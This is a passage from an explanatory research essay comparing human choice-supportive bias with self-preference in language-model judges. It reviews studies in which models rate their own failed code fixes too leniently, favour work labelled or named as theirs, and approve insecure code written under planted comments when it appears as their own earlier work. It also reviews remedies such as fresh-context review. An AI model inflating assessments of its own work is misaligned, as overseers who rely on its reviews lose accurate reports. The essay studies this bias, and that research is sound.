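The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Who actually made the work had no significant effect. The label's effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how far the ingredients depended on one another.

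### A bonus for the judge or a penalty for machines

Compared with their blind scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another language model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores (by 0.28 points), and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores (by 0.34). Averaged over all ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the other label subtracted about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap was a penalty for work labelled as another model's.

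That penalty may have little to do with ownership. Unlike "your own selection", the phrase "another language model" explicitly attributes the selection to a machine. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges of literary style chose the AI-written text about 30 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and about 64 per cent when they were false. The same change of labels shifted people's choices by only 14 percentage points. If model judges mark down anything labelled as machine-written, even a judge with no attachment to its own work would give lower scores under the "another language model" label.

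Chae and colleagues avoided brand names, but Saraf and colleagues used them in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and one another's writing. Gemini chose its own work 45 per cent of the time without labels, but only 11 per cent of the time with correct labels. When the researchers changed the names, it favoured work labelled "Claude". Gemini seems to have responded to the reputation of the names, and may not have identified which one was its own.

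Chae and colleagues repeated their labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models and rephrased by another model in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale compared with the "other" label. It raised scores for novelty and excitement, had no significant effect on expected effectiveness, and lowered feasibility by 0.12 points. A general tendency to favour one's own work would not lower any of the scores. The judges may instead have learned to expect their own ideas to be bold but hard to carry out.

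### Code in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues varied where the item appeared in the transcript instead of labelling it. They had models fix software problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from public code repositories, and rate whether each fix was correct. The benchmark's tests showed which fixes worked. Models rated a fix in a new conversation, in the turn after it appeared, or in the same response in which they wrote it.

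The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failed ones with a statistic called the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{works}} > r_{\text{fails}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{works}} = r_{\text{fails}})$$

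GPT-5 was best at telling its working fixes from its failed ones when it rated them in a new conversation. Its AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.99 there, 0.92 when the fix was in its previous turn and 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same response as the fix. Given 100 pairs of one working and one failed fix, it would put about 1, 8 and 11 pairs in the wrong order in these three settings.

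GPT-5 recognised nearly all of its failed fixes as failures in a new conversation, so not knowing the right answer cannot explain this result, though it could explain why a judge backed its own wrong answer in the blind tests. General leniency alone does not explain it either, because adding the same amount to every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged. The ratings of failed fixes rose more than those of working ones, perhaps partly because working fixes already had high ratings and so had less room to rise.

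The wording of the prompt for the new conversation might also have led to harsher ratings. If so, the same difference should appear when a model rates another model's code. But when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the fixes appeared in Claude's own turns. Khullar and colleagues compared many other pairs of models and found that ratings rose most when the judge had actually written the code. They found a similar bias in models' ratings of risk.

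The turn can matter even when the model did not write the text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's turn or in the user's message and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. He defined the "blind spot" as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's turn}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}$$

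Some models correct fewer errors in their own turn than they do when the same errors appear in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason at length before they answer. At that average, a model that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 in its own turn. The blind spot was small or negative in models trained to reason.

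However, nobody asked these models to check the answer. A user's wrong statement invites a correction, whereas a model that has just given an answer normally stops there. Khullar and colleagues had models give a rating in every version, so their results are better evidence that the judgement itself changed. Those results also fit a finding in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) that a second review helps when it is done in a fresh session.

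### Can models recognise their own text?

Khullar and colleagues' explanation requires models to recognise their own code in some way. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on this ability. They showed a model one or two texts, either in a user's message or as its own earlier turns, and asked it to identify its own writing. Models did best with two texts side by side in a user's message. They did little better than chance with a single text presented as their own earlier turn, the setup closest to the code experiment.

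Models tended to claim whichever text they considered better, which partly explains their success at recognising their own work. Strong models therefore appeared to recognise their work when they compared it with that of weak models. When the models were equally strong, most judges still did slightly better than chance.

This makes it less likely that a model defends code because it recognises the code as its own. But a model may respond differently to its own text even if it can't identify it. Another model's code may fit less naturally into the model's turn than code it would have been likely to write itself.

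St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to identify certain texts as their own, which tests more directly whether a belief about authorship affects judgement. After training to identify its own text in pairs, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before. When the researchers instead trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own answers lower after learning to recognise them.

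The preference for another model's text cannot come from a model recognizing its own text better. However, these models already linked authorship with quality before the training, so learning to claim a style may also have taught them that the style was good. A judge could then prefer the style without treating it as its own.

### Multiple-choice answers and essays

Khullar and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles Brehm's free-choice experiment. The model rated every option in a multiple-choice question, chose one and rated them all again. The questions included 1,200 from school and university subjects, 600 about ethics and 1,000 invented ones. The invented questions had no right answer, so if the model favoured its choice on those, it was not because it knew the answer.

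Models raised the rating of the option they had chosen, but this effect was weaker and varied more between models than the effect on code. The choice may only have revealed an existing preference, which was Chen and Risen's objection to Brehm's method. The experiment partly avoids this problem because the model made a choice in every version, and only the way the prompt presented that choice differed. The researchers also inserted options the model had not chosen, to check whether ratings rise for any option already in place.

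Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate how harmful fixed essays on ethical questions were, with each essay presented either neutrally or as the model's own. On average, only three models were more lenient towards essays presented as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest shift in its own favour, at 0.74 points out of ten. The other seven were harsher, by up to 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. These averages seem to conflict with the paper's description of shifts in the model's favour as more common than shifts against it, though both could be true if the shifts against the model were rarer but larger.

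These essays came from other sources, so the result is consistent with the finding that the bias is strongest for work the model actually produced. It also shows that apparent ownership can make a model stricter. A model may hold itself to a higher standard when judging whether "its" essay could do harm.

### A name as the only link

A model can also favour something it had no part in making. In their study of models' own names, Lehr and colleagues gave models eight pleasant words, such as "joy" and "peace", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "agony". After each word, the model wrote one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini". On the public chat website, GPT-4o gave its own name to the pleasant words and Gemini's to the unpleasant ones in 98 per cent of its answers. Through the API, with no name assigned, the figure was 53 per cent.

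The researchers then used the system prompt to give the model either its true name or the name of the rival in the comparison. The table shows the average share of words that the model assigned in favour of its true name, where 50 per cent means no preference.

| Model and comparison | No name given | True name given | Rival's name given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "GPT" against "Gemini" | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
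| GPT-4o, "GPT" against "Claude" | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, "Gemini" against "GPT" | not given | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, "Gemini" against "Claude" | not given | 90% | 12% |

The preference reversed to follow the assigned name in every row but one, where it disappeared. It also followed the name of an invented model, Kingo, which the models could have known nothing about. Mentioning a name was not enough to create a preference for it, because "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model.

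These percentages exaggerate how strong the preference is. The prompt told models to choose a name for every word and not to answer randomly, so even a slight leaning was likely to affect all 16 choices. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that it had based its choices on each model's "perceived brand persona".

Ratings on a seven-point scale give a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager and had GPT-4o rate a candidate who praised one model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was assigned the name ChatGPT, it gave the candidate 5.17 for praising GPT and 4.98 for praising Gemini. When it was assigned the name Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The assigned name shifted its preference by about a quarter of a point. The shift was 0.70 points when GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot that ran on one of the two models. The assigned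 name had a significant effect in 11 of 12 such tests.

Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results, so Lehr and colleagues reject the idea that the models were only playing a part. But that instruction did not tell the models to give up the part, and an actor playing a loyal employee may well claim to be unbiased. Their pronoun test is more convincing. When given no name, both models linked words such as "me" with good words and words such as "them" with bad ones. This suggests that the models already had a positive association with "me", and that the prompt supplied the name it applied to.

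Newer models may be less easily swayed than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, since Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same scores when Anthropic told it that Claude had produced a transcript.

### Do labels matter?

Khullar and colleagues report that telling a model who wrote a piece of work does not by itself produce the bias, while Chae and colleagues found that two short labels were enough to produce it. In the code study, the researchers told models that they had written a piece of code, told them that another model had, or did not mention an author. Each model's average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten across these three versions.

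Much of the disagreement comes from the scales and from what each group considers a small effect. On Khullar and colleagues' scale, the 0.43-point gap for story ingredients would be about 0.7 points, and the gap for research proposals about 0.2. The gaps for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would each be about half a point, close to the limit that Khullar and colleagues give for earlier models from the same companies. Among the companies in both studies, only Google has a model well above that limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose gap would be about 1.1 points. Khullar and colleagues call a half-point difference small because they compare it with the much larger effect of a model's own turn, a comparison that Chae and colleagues did not have.

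The size of the measured gap also depends on the baseline. For story ingredients, the "own" label added only about 0.15 points to the blind score, or a quarter of a point on the other scale. Comparing that label with no label would therefore show very little of the gap. The full gap appears only when the "own" label is compared with the "another language model" label.

Labels may still affect judgements of taste more than judgements of fact. Nothing in a list of story ingredients proves that a score of 5 is wrong, so even a weak hint can change it, whereas code contains evidence that a judge can check. The effect was smaller for research proposals, which fits this explanation because a proposal gives a judge more to assess than a list of ingredients does. But Khullar and colleagues tested their labels on ratings of security, not correctness, and Chae and colleagues used no task with checkable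 answers. Labels also seem to matter when answers can be checked, since Gemma 3 12B stopped defending quiz answers that the prompt credited to another model.

The two studies had no models in common, so the difference could also come from the models. Within the story experiment alone, the gap between labels was more than three times as large for one of the Qwen models as for Llama 4 Maverick.

To settle the question, researchers would have to use the same models, items and scale throughout. They could collect code fixes, half written by the model acting as judge and half by another model, and ask the judge to rate whether each fix works and how elegant it is. The label on each fix would credit the judge, another language model or "someone else", or name no author. Each fix would appear either in one of the judge's own earlier turns or in an earlier message from the user.

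Moving text from a user's message to the model's own turn changes both its apparent author and its position in the conversation, and Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the two. The researchers could insert a short, unrelated exchange after the fix in every version, so that the same amount of text separates the fix from the request for a rating. They could also add a label that contradicts the turn's apparent author, such as a note that another model wrote the previous reply.

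If labels affect only matters of taste, they should change the ratings for elegance but not for correctness. If judges penalise machines but not outsiders, fixes by "someone else" should score about as well as unlabelled ones. The contradictory label would test whether GPT-5 overrates failed code fixes because it takes them for its own. If it does, a believable note that another model wrote them should bring its AUROC back towards 0.99. If the figure stays near 0.9, the turn or the familiar code must affect the rating regardless of the stated author.

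## Are the causes the same in people and in models?

In at least some experiments, people and language models both stick to answers they have given. Both may also rate work more highly when told it is theirs. Whether these behaviours have the same causes depends on what counts as the same cause.

### Behaviour, computation and purpose

Two systems show the same behaviour if the same change in their situation moves their answers in the same direction. They share a computation if they also reach the answer by the same steps, such as recalling that they chose something and inferring that it must be good. They share a purpose if those steps do the same job for both, such as sparing them regret.

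None of these guarantees the others. Matyas and colleagues wrote procedures for three theories of dissonance, and the procedures used different steps to produce similar ratings of a dull task. A shopkeeper and a tax inspector may add up the same receipts for different reasons. To compare computations, researchers need cases where one possible cause is missing or altered.

### Memory of the choice

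Most theories of why people change their preferences after a choice assume that they remember choosing. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested this with 12 patients who had great difficulty forming new memories and 12 other people of similar age. Each person ranked 15 art prints, chose between two pairs of them (the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and those they had ranked 6th and 12th), and then ranked all 15 again.

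The chosen and rejected pairs moved apart by 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 places among the others. But when the patients recognised a print from the choice, they were right about whether they had chosen it only 44 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The others were right 91 per cent of the time.

If people can change their preferences without remembering the choice, they differ sharply from models. Gemma 3 12B became no more confident in its first answer when that answer was hidden from the transcript. Giving an answer doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they hold no trace of an answer that is missing from the context. Lieberman and colleagues accept that a person's liking for a print could change at the moment of choosing and last after they forget the choice.

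However, the choices in their experiment may have revealed which prints the patients already preferred, a flaw that Chen and Risen later identified. Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues repeated the test with a control for this in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (2017). Twelve patients with a milder memory impairment, and a matched group without one, rated holiday destinations twice. They chose between similarly rated destinations either before or after the second rating. The gap between the patients' ratings of chosen and rejected destinations grew a great deal when they chose before the second rating, but no more than when they chose after it.

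In both groups, choosing first increased the spread only for choices that people later remembered. For choices the patients had forgotten, the data were 4.4 times more likely if choosing had no effect than if it had one.

The patients reported only 26.8 per cent of their choices correctly, and guessing would have given 25 per cent, so many of their "remembered" choices may have been lucky guesses. The result held when Chammat and colleagues counted only choices that the patients also felt they remembered. But the memory test came last, so liking could still have affected memory rather than the reverse. Someone who has come to like Rome more may conclude that they must have chosen it. Brain scans of 20 healthy adults are some evidence against this. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, which helps people recall events, was more active when people had already made a choice that they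 would later remember.

Chammat and colleagues think people change their preferences when they rate the items again and recall what they chose. If so, much of the contrast with models disappears, since both need access to the earlier choice, a person through memory and a model through a transcript.

### Discomfort

Festinger's theory also requires people to feel uneasy about what they have done. Zanna and Cooper tested this in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974) by giving people something else to blame for the feeling. They had 77 male students take a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment, and then write an essay against their own opinion, with either high or low choice about whether to write it. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no side effects.

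Among students who expected no side effects from the pill, those with high choice changed their opinions more than those with low choice. This difference almost vanished among students who expected the pill to make them tense, presumably because they blamed it for their unease. The difference was largest among students who expected the pill to relax them, perhaps because they thought any unease they felt despite the pill must be especially strong.

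In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves reported that a real sedative reduced the change of opinion and a stimulant increased it. Physical measurements gave a less clear result. In *Dissonance arousal*, Croyle and Cooper recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in 30 students. Students who had freely written against their own opinion showed more rises in skin conductance than the others but did not change their opinions.

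This evidence for discomfort is now fairly weak. The pill experiment had only about 13 students in each of its six conditions. It also used discomfort to explain why opinions change more under high choice than under low choice. Vaidis and colleagues did not find that difference in 39 laboratories, so there may be no difference to explain.

GPT-4o shifted more after a free choice, although researchers dispute why. Repeating the pill experiment on a model would not show that the model feels anything like discomfort, because it could have learned the expected result from psychology textbooks. Researchers could test this better by searching for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model has argued against its usual view, suppressing it, and asking for the rating again. If the rating still shifted just as far, that pattern could not be the cause.

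### Monkeys and small children

Capuchin monkeys cannot have learned a bias by reading about it. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) gave six of them a version of the sticker test they had used with four-year-olds, using M&M's of different colours. They assumed that a monkey liked three colours equally if it fetched them about equally fast. After choosing one of two colours, the monkeys took the third colour instead of the rejected one in 60 per cent of trials. When the experimenters had given them no choice between the first two, the monkeys took the third colour in 38 per cent.

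Chen and Risen's objection to the sticker test applies here too, because slight but stable preferences would produce a figure of about two-thirds after a real choice.

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) responded in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* with choices that could not reveal a preference. They had 96 four-year-olds each take a toy, without looking, from a stocking that held two. Half of the children picked either toy, and the other half took the one the experimenter had moved to the top. Each child then chose between that stocking, which still held the other toy, and a second stocking with a third toy. Sixty-seven per cent of the children who had picked for themselves chose the second stocking, compared with 35 per cent of the others. A wish to try a new stocking cannot explain the difference, since it would affect both groups.

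The researchers also tricked seven capuchins into believing that they had chosen between two Skittles when only one was available. The monkeys took a third colour 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they had no apparent choice.

Both results are weaker than they look. Nearly half of the gap between the groups of children arose because those given no choice tended to prefer the toy they had not been given. The monkeys' 60 per cent was only marginally different from chance. Chammat and colleagues add that each monkey made ten choices in a row, so earlier choices could have influenced later ones.

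Researchers also disagree about when the effect first appears. Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, tested 200 children aged 16 to 36 months and found that blind choices changed preferences only from about 26 months. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, by contrast, reports an effect in infants too young to speak. West, Beckman and colleagues (2010), in *The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance*, gave a similar test to seven monkeys, three chimpanzees, six parrots and four bears. They found no effect overall, but did find one when they analysed the primates separately.

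If the effect in monkeys is real, it probably doesn't require an elaborate idea of oneself. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had expected the effect to develop along with children's self-concept, but found no relationship between the two. A model's lack of a human self is therefore a poor reason to rule out a shared computation. The effect may still have a different origin in models, because a monkey can't have learned from language to avoid a sweet it has rejected, while a model could learn the same behaviour from stories about people who justify their choices.

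### Effort and loss

Even pigeons seem to value what they have worked for. In studies that Egan and colleagues review, pigeons prefer a feeder that they associate with more pecking. One explanation is contrast, meaning that food is a bigger improvement after many pecks than after one. Contrast requires a state that gets worse during the work and better with the reward.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of human effort. It goes through much the same steps to produce its thousandth token as its tenth, and it doesn't tire. The only record of its work is the text in its context, so effort could affect its later judgement only through the length or content of that text. Ni's results give no sign of such an effect. When a model was shown its full working, a bare note was hardly less likely to change its answer than when it was shown only the conclusion.

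Training reduces a quantity that developers call "loss", which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It guides changes to the model's weights during training and has no role when the model later names a price. The reversed price gap that Tak and colleagues found is not evidence of loss aversion either.

### Text, imitation and character

Other possible causes come from the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model could learn that a speaker who says "b" on one line rarely says "a" on the next, which would make repeating an earlier answer the most likely continuation. It could also learn to imitate the way people defend their choices. In the second stage, the model learns to act as an assistant, and a coherent character would normally stand by what it has said.

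Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can help separate these explanations. If predicting or imitating text is enough to produce the bias, base models should show it too. If the bias comes from the assistant's character, it should appear or grow in the second stage of training.

So far, the evidence is mixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models mostly keep the cognitive biases they acquired in pretraining, even when researchers swap the finetuning data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models, except for one Qwen model, almost never follow misleading cues that sway their alignment-tuned versions. These results may concern different things, since a model could learn from text how people weigh up a situation and only later learn to respond to hints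 in a conversation. Base models might also ignore such cues because they use context less in general.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied self-preference directly by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. Both models then favoured their own answers less than the companies' finished versions did, but the preference did not disappear. Differences in later training therefore seem to cause part of the preference, and the rest may date from pretraining.

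Where an answer appears in the transcript also affects how confident a model is in it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense took exam questions with four options and presented each option as the answer, once in the model's turn and once in the user's. Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an option when it was in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. A model's real preferences cannot explain this, because every option appeared in both places and three-quarters of the options were wrong.

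This result fits the idea of a trained character, since the second stage teaches the model to treat the assistant's turns as its own. Lehr and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o favoured whichever name the system prompt gave it also fits. But a model that only continues text should also make each speaker agree with themselves, so neither result rules out that simpler explanation.

### One's own answer as evidence

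Another cause, Kumaran and colleagues suggest, is that a model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. This can be sensible. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose that people judge their own decisions much as they would judge someone else's. On this account, a person's choice depends on one internal impression of the evidence and their confidence on another, related but not identical. Someone who presses a button for "left" can use that action as evidence about the first impression, which may contain information the second lacks. In one of the simulations, the second impression favoured neither side, yet confidence in the choice was about 70 per cent.

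If the two impressions are identical, the action adds no information. Gemma 3 12B was roughly in this situation when it was shown its first answer again.

Suppose that a model's answer to a two-option question has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If an independent source of equal accuracy agrees, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.5625}{0.625} = 0.90$$

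Over 1,600 such questions, the model and the source would both be right on 900 and both wrong on 100, so they would be right 90 per cent of the time when they agree. But if the "source" is only the model's first answer shown again, the two agree on all 1,600 questions and are right on 1,200, which is still 75 per cent. A model that raises its confidence to 90 per cent in that case has counted the same evidence twice.

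Double counting of this kind is not enough to explain Gemma's behaviour. It can never raise confidence by more than about 15 percentage points, whatever the starting point, and Kumaran and colleagues found an average rise of 21. Starting from 75 per cent, the model would have to count its answer three times to gain that much. (The exact size of the rise depends on how the researchers converted the model's raw scores into confidence.)

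Double counting also cannot explain why the effect disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model. Another model might know something that Gemma does not, so its answer deserves more weight than a repeat of Gemma's own. The same problem arises with the exam questions, where the models were less confident in an option that came from the user, even though the user could have been an independent source.

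People's confidence also seems to move in a different direction from Gemma's. Fleming and Daw predict that people will be less confident on average when they rate their confidence after acting rather than before, because they sometimes realise they have just made a mistake. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that tested this. In both, acting first made people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in one it lowered their confidence. The comparison with Gemma is loose, because the model had already answered in both conditions and only the visibility of its answer changed.

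### The case for a shared computation

A better candidate for a shared computation is commitment, in which a person or model stops considering the option it has rejected. In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) asked people to judge which category a pattern's orientation belonged to and then estimate its exact angle. The participants' estimates were biased towards agreement with their first judgement, as though they had accepted it as true.

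Suppose someone thinks that a line tilts 1 degree left, 1 degree right or 3 degrees right, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Their best estimate is 1 degree right. If they decide that it tilts right and then rule out the leftward tilt, the other two possibilities have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and the estimate becomes 1.67 degrees right, even though they have learned nothing new about the line. Luu and Stocker compare this bias with the changes in preference that psychologists attribute to cognitive dissonance.

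Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of commitment and argue that brains and models have both arrived at the same strategy of giving up some accuracy to stay consistent. Gemma's results fit this fairly well. Full commitment would raise its confidence by 25 points, from 75 to 100 per cent, which is closer to the observed gain of 21 points than double counting can get. Without advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. Both people and models can also be led to favour an option by being told they chose it.

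However, commitment is useful to people for reasons that do not apply to a model in this experiment. A person's impression of a line fades, and "it tilted right" is easier to remember than a range of angles and probabilities. Gemma still had the whole question in its context. It also usually abandoned a planted wrong answer about which number was even. If it had ruled out the other option, it should have kept that answer.

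The purposes look more clearly different. Chammat and colleagues speculate that the change in people's preferences keeps their beliefs and values in line with what they remember doing. Kumaran and colleagues mention that it may also reduce regret and simplify planning, since people usually can't undo their actions. A model that answers a quiz has no later life to plan. Training may still have favoured consistency if the people who rated the model's answers disliked contradictions, but that consistency would benefit the raters rather than the model.

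Overall, the evidence for a shared computation is suggestive for holding on to an answer and very thin for effort and ownership. Some of the most useful predictions still need testing. Double counting and commitment, for example, predict very different gains in confidence when a model sees its own answer:

| Confidence before seeing the answer | Gain from double counting | Gain from full commitment |
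|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| 75% | 15 points | 25 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 5 points |

Kumaran and colleagues recorded both confidence levels for every question, so sorting their results by the first level would show which prediction is more accurate. They also suggest testing models trained without human feedback. If those models favour visible answers just as strongly, training on people's ratings cannot be the main cause.

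Another test would use a model that reasons at length before it answers. Researchers could delete the reasoning and keep only the answer, which would then contain information that the model could not quickly work out again. A model that treats its answers as evidence in the way Fleming and Daw describe should give this answer more weight than one it produced without reasoning. If it gave both the same weight, it would be following a habit of consistency regardless of how strong the evidence was.

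## Does it help to hide authorship or hand the judgement to someone else?

If a bank worries that a loan officer is too attached to a bad loan, it can give the file to another officer. Similarly, a developer who worries that a model will judge its own code too leniently can ask another model to review it, or use the same model without the conversation in which it wrote the code. The bank and the developer don't need to know what causes the bias, which is useful because the causes may differ between people and models.

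### Managers and the people they hired

Organisational researchers call this kind of attachment escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the example of the Long Island Lighting Company, which expected to pay $70 million for a nuclear power plant and spent over $6 billion before abandoning it without ever operating it commercially.

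Managers can be attached to people in the same way. Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors' ratings of their real employees in a large public-sector organisation. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) reports that these supervisors gave higher ratings to employees they had helped to hire and had wanted than to employees they had no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to employees hired against their advice, though this effect was weaker.

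This is only a correlation. Supervisors who help with hiring may pick people who are better at the job, and Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' work. *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias* (Kramer and Maas, 2020) avoided this problem with an experiment that controlled whether participants had recommended an employee for promotion. Participants' later ratings followed the recommendation, so skill at picking good employees cannot explain the result.

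Angelovski and colleagues compared managers' grades for their employees with grades from people who knew nothing about the hiring. They had 384 students play managers and employees in small firms. Each manager read six candidates' answers to a personality questionnaire and hired one. "Top management" then assigned the manager one of the rejected candidates. The firm also had a third employee from the start. All three employees answered two open questions about a business case, and the manager graded the answers from 0 to 100. Three outside graders with experience of marking such work also graded the answers, without knowing who had written them. The table gives the average grades in the basic version, which had 30 managers.

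| Employee | Outside graders | Manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the manager | 56.0 | 72.0 | +16.0 |
| Passed over by the manager | 56.2 | 62.3 | +6.1 |
| There from the start | 59.9 | 65.0 | +5.1 |

Managers were more generous than the outside graders to everyone, but by about 10 points more to the person they had hired.

The employees who had been there from the start also graded their two colleagues. They had not hired anyone, and their grades did not affect anyone's pay, but they knew whom the manager had picked. They gave that person 67.1 and the one passed over 53.1, while the outside graders found almost no difference between the two. Handing the judgement to someone else may therefore achieve little if the new judge knows about the choice, especially if their boss made it.

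In another version, managers earned more if the outside graders thought well of their employees' work, and the bias was smaller but still present. Managers no longer clearly favoured the person they had hired, but they tended to mark down the one they had passed over. After subtracting the difference that the outside graders saw, the gap between the two was 7.4 points, compared with 9.9 in the basic version.

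### New executives and bad loans

Outside the laboratory, a change of staff sometimes separates the person who made a decision from the person who reviews it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted how much money a bank set aside for loan losses and how many bad loans it wrote off. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which makes it less likely that bad loans were causing the turnover.

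This too is a correlation. Pressure from regulators, for example, could lead a bank both to replace its executives and to clean up its accounts. New executives also have a reason to write off loans early, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors. And the old executives may have known the loans were bad but kept them on the books to protect their reputations. In that case, replacing them would still reveal the losses sooner, but the reason would not be that they had overrated their own decisions.

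Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the same advice in a working organisation and found "conditional support" for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*).

### Setting a price for someone else

Letting an agent decide could also shrink the gap between selling and buying prices, but only if the gap comes from the owner's sense of loss. If it comes from a dislike of bad deals or a habit of haggling, the agent could share that too.

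When Shu's participants set prices for other people, owning a mug themselves still influenced the prices they chose. A person who doesn't own a mug would therefore probably give a more detached opinion on what to charge for one.

### Leaving the choice out

People cannot forget a choice on request. The request reminds them of it, and they also remember the options, their reasons and the outcome. Waiting for them to forget is unreliable too, because Henkel and Mather found that people who misremember a choice tend to favour the option they believe they chose. Organisations give the judgement to someone else because they cannot remove the first person's memory of the choice.

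A developer can make a model forget its answer just by leaving that turn out of the transcript. Forgetting is therefore the easiest remedy to transfer from people to models, although in people it happens only by accident or illness.

For GPT-5's code, judging in a fresh context alone raised the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99. In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files that led models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve it. The models were five times more likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own earlier work than when it appeared in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues therefore consider the problem relatively easy to avoid. Developers may still be tempted to ask for a review in the same conversation, because it is simpler and reuses computation already done on the text. They may also miss the bias if they test the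 reviewer on code from other sources, where it is often weak or absent.

Removing only the earlier answer while the conversation continues has more mixed effects. It eliminated Gemma 3 12B's overconfidence but left the model too easily swayed by an adviser who disagreed. In Ni's tests, it made Qwen3.5-27B more open to both corrections and misleading notes. Whether to hide the answer therefore depends on how reliable the new information is likely to be.

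A fresh context can also leave out information the judge needs. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to ignore a failing test because the test is faulty. A reviewer that sees only the finished code would report the failure as a mistake. The developer can copy the user's instructions and the test results into the new conversation and omit the agent's account of why its code is right. But that account may be the only record of something important, such as a fault the agent found in another file. Including it could make the reviewer more lenient, though, since Ni found that worked reasoning supported an answer just as well when the prompt credited it to someone else. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so their results don't show how much a reviewer would miss after a long session.

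A fresh context also does not remove a preference that comes from the text itself. When the eight newer models ranked medical answers without names, they still ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did.

### Rewording the answer

If a judge favours an answer because of its style, changing the style should help. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Two models each chose an option and gave a reason, and one of them then judged which answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng used only pairs with one right answer, and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. They focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

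They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges. The first two columns of figures show how often the judge picked the right answer when its own was wrong. The last shows the change in its accuracy across both those cases and the ones where its own answer was right.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced | Change in overall accuracy |
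|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.26% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.05% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.33% |

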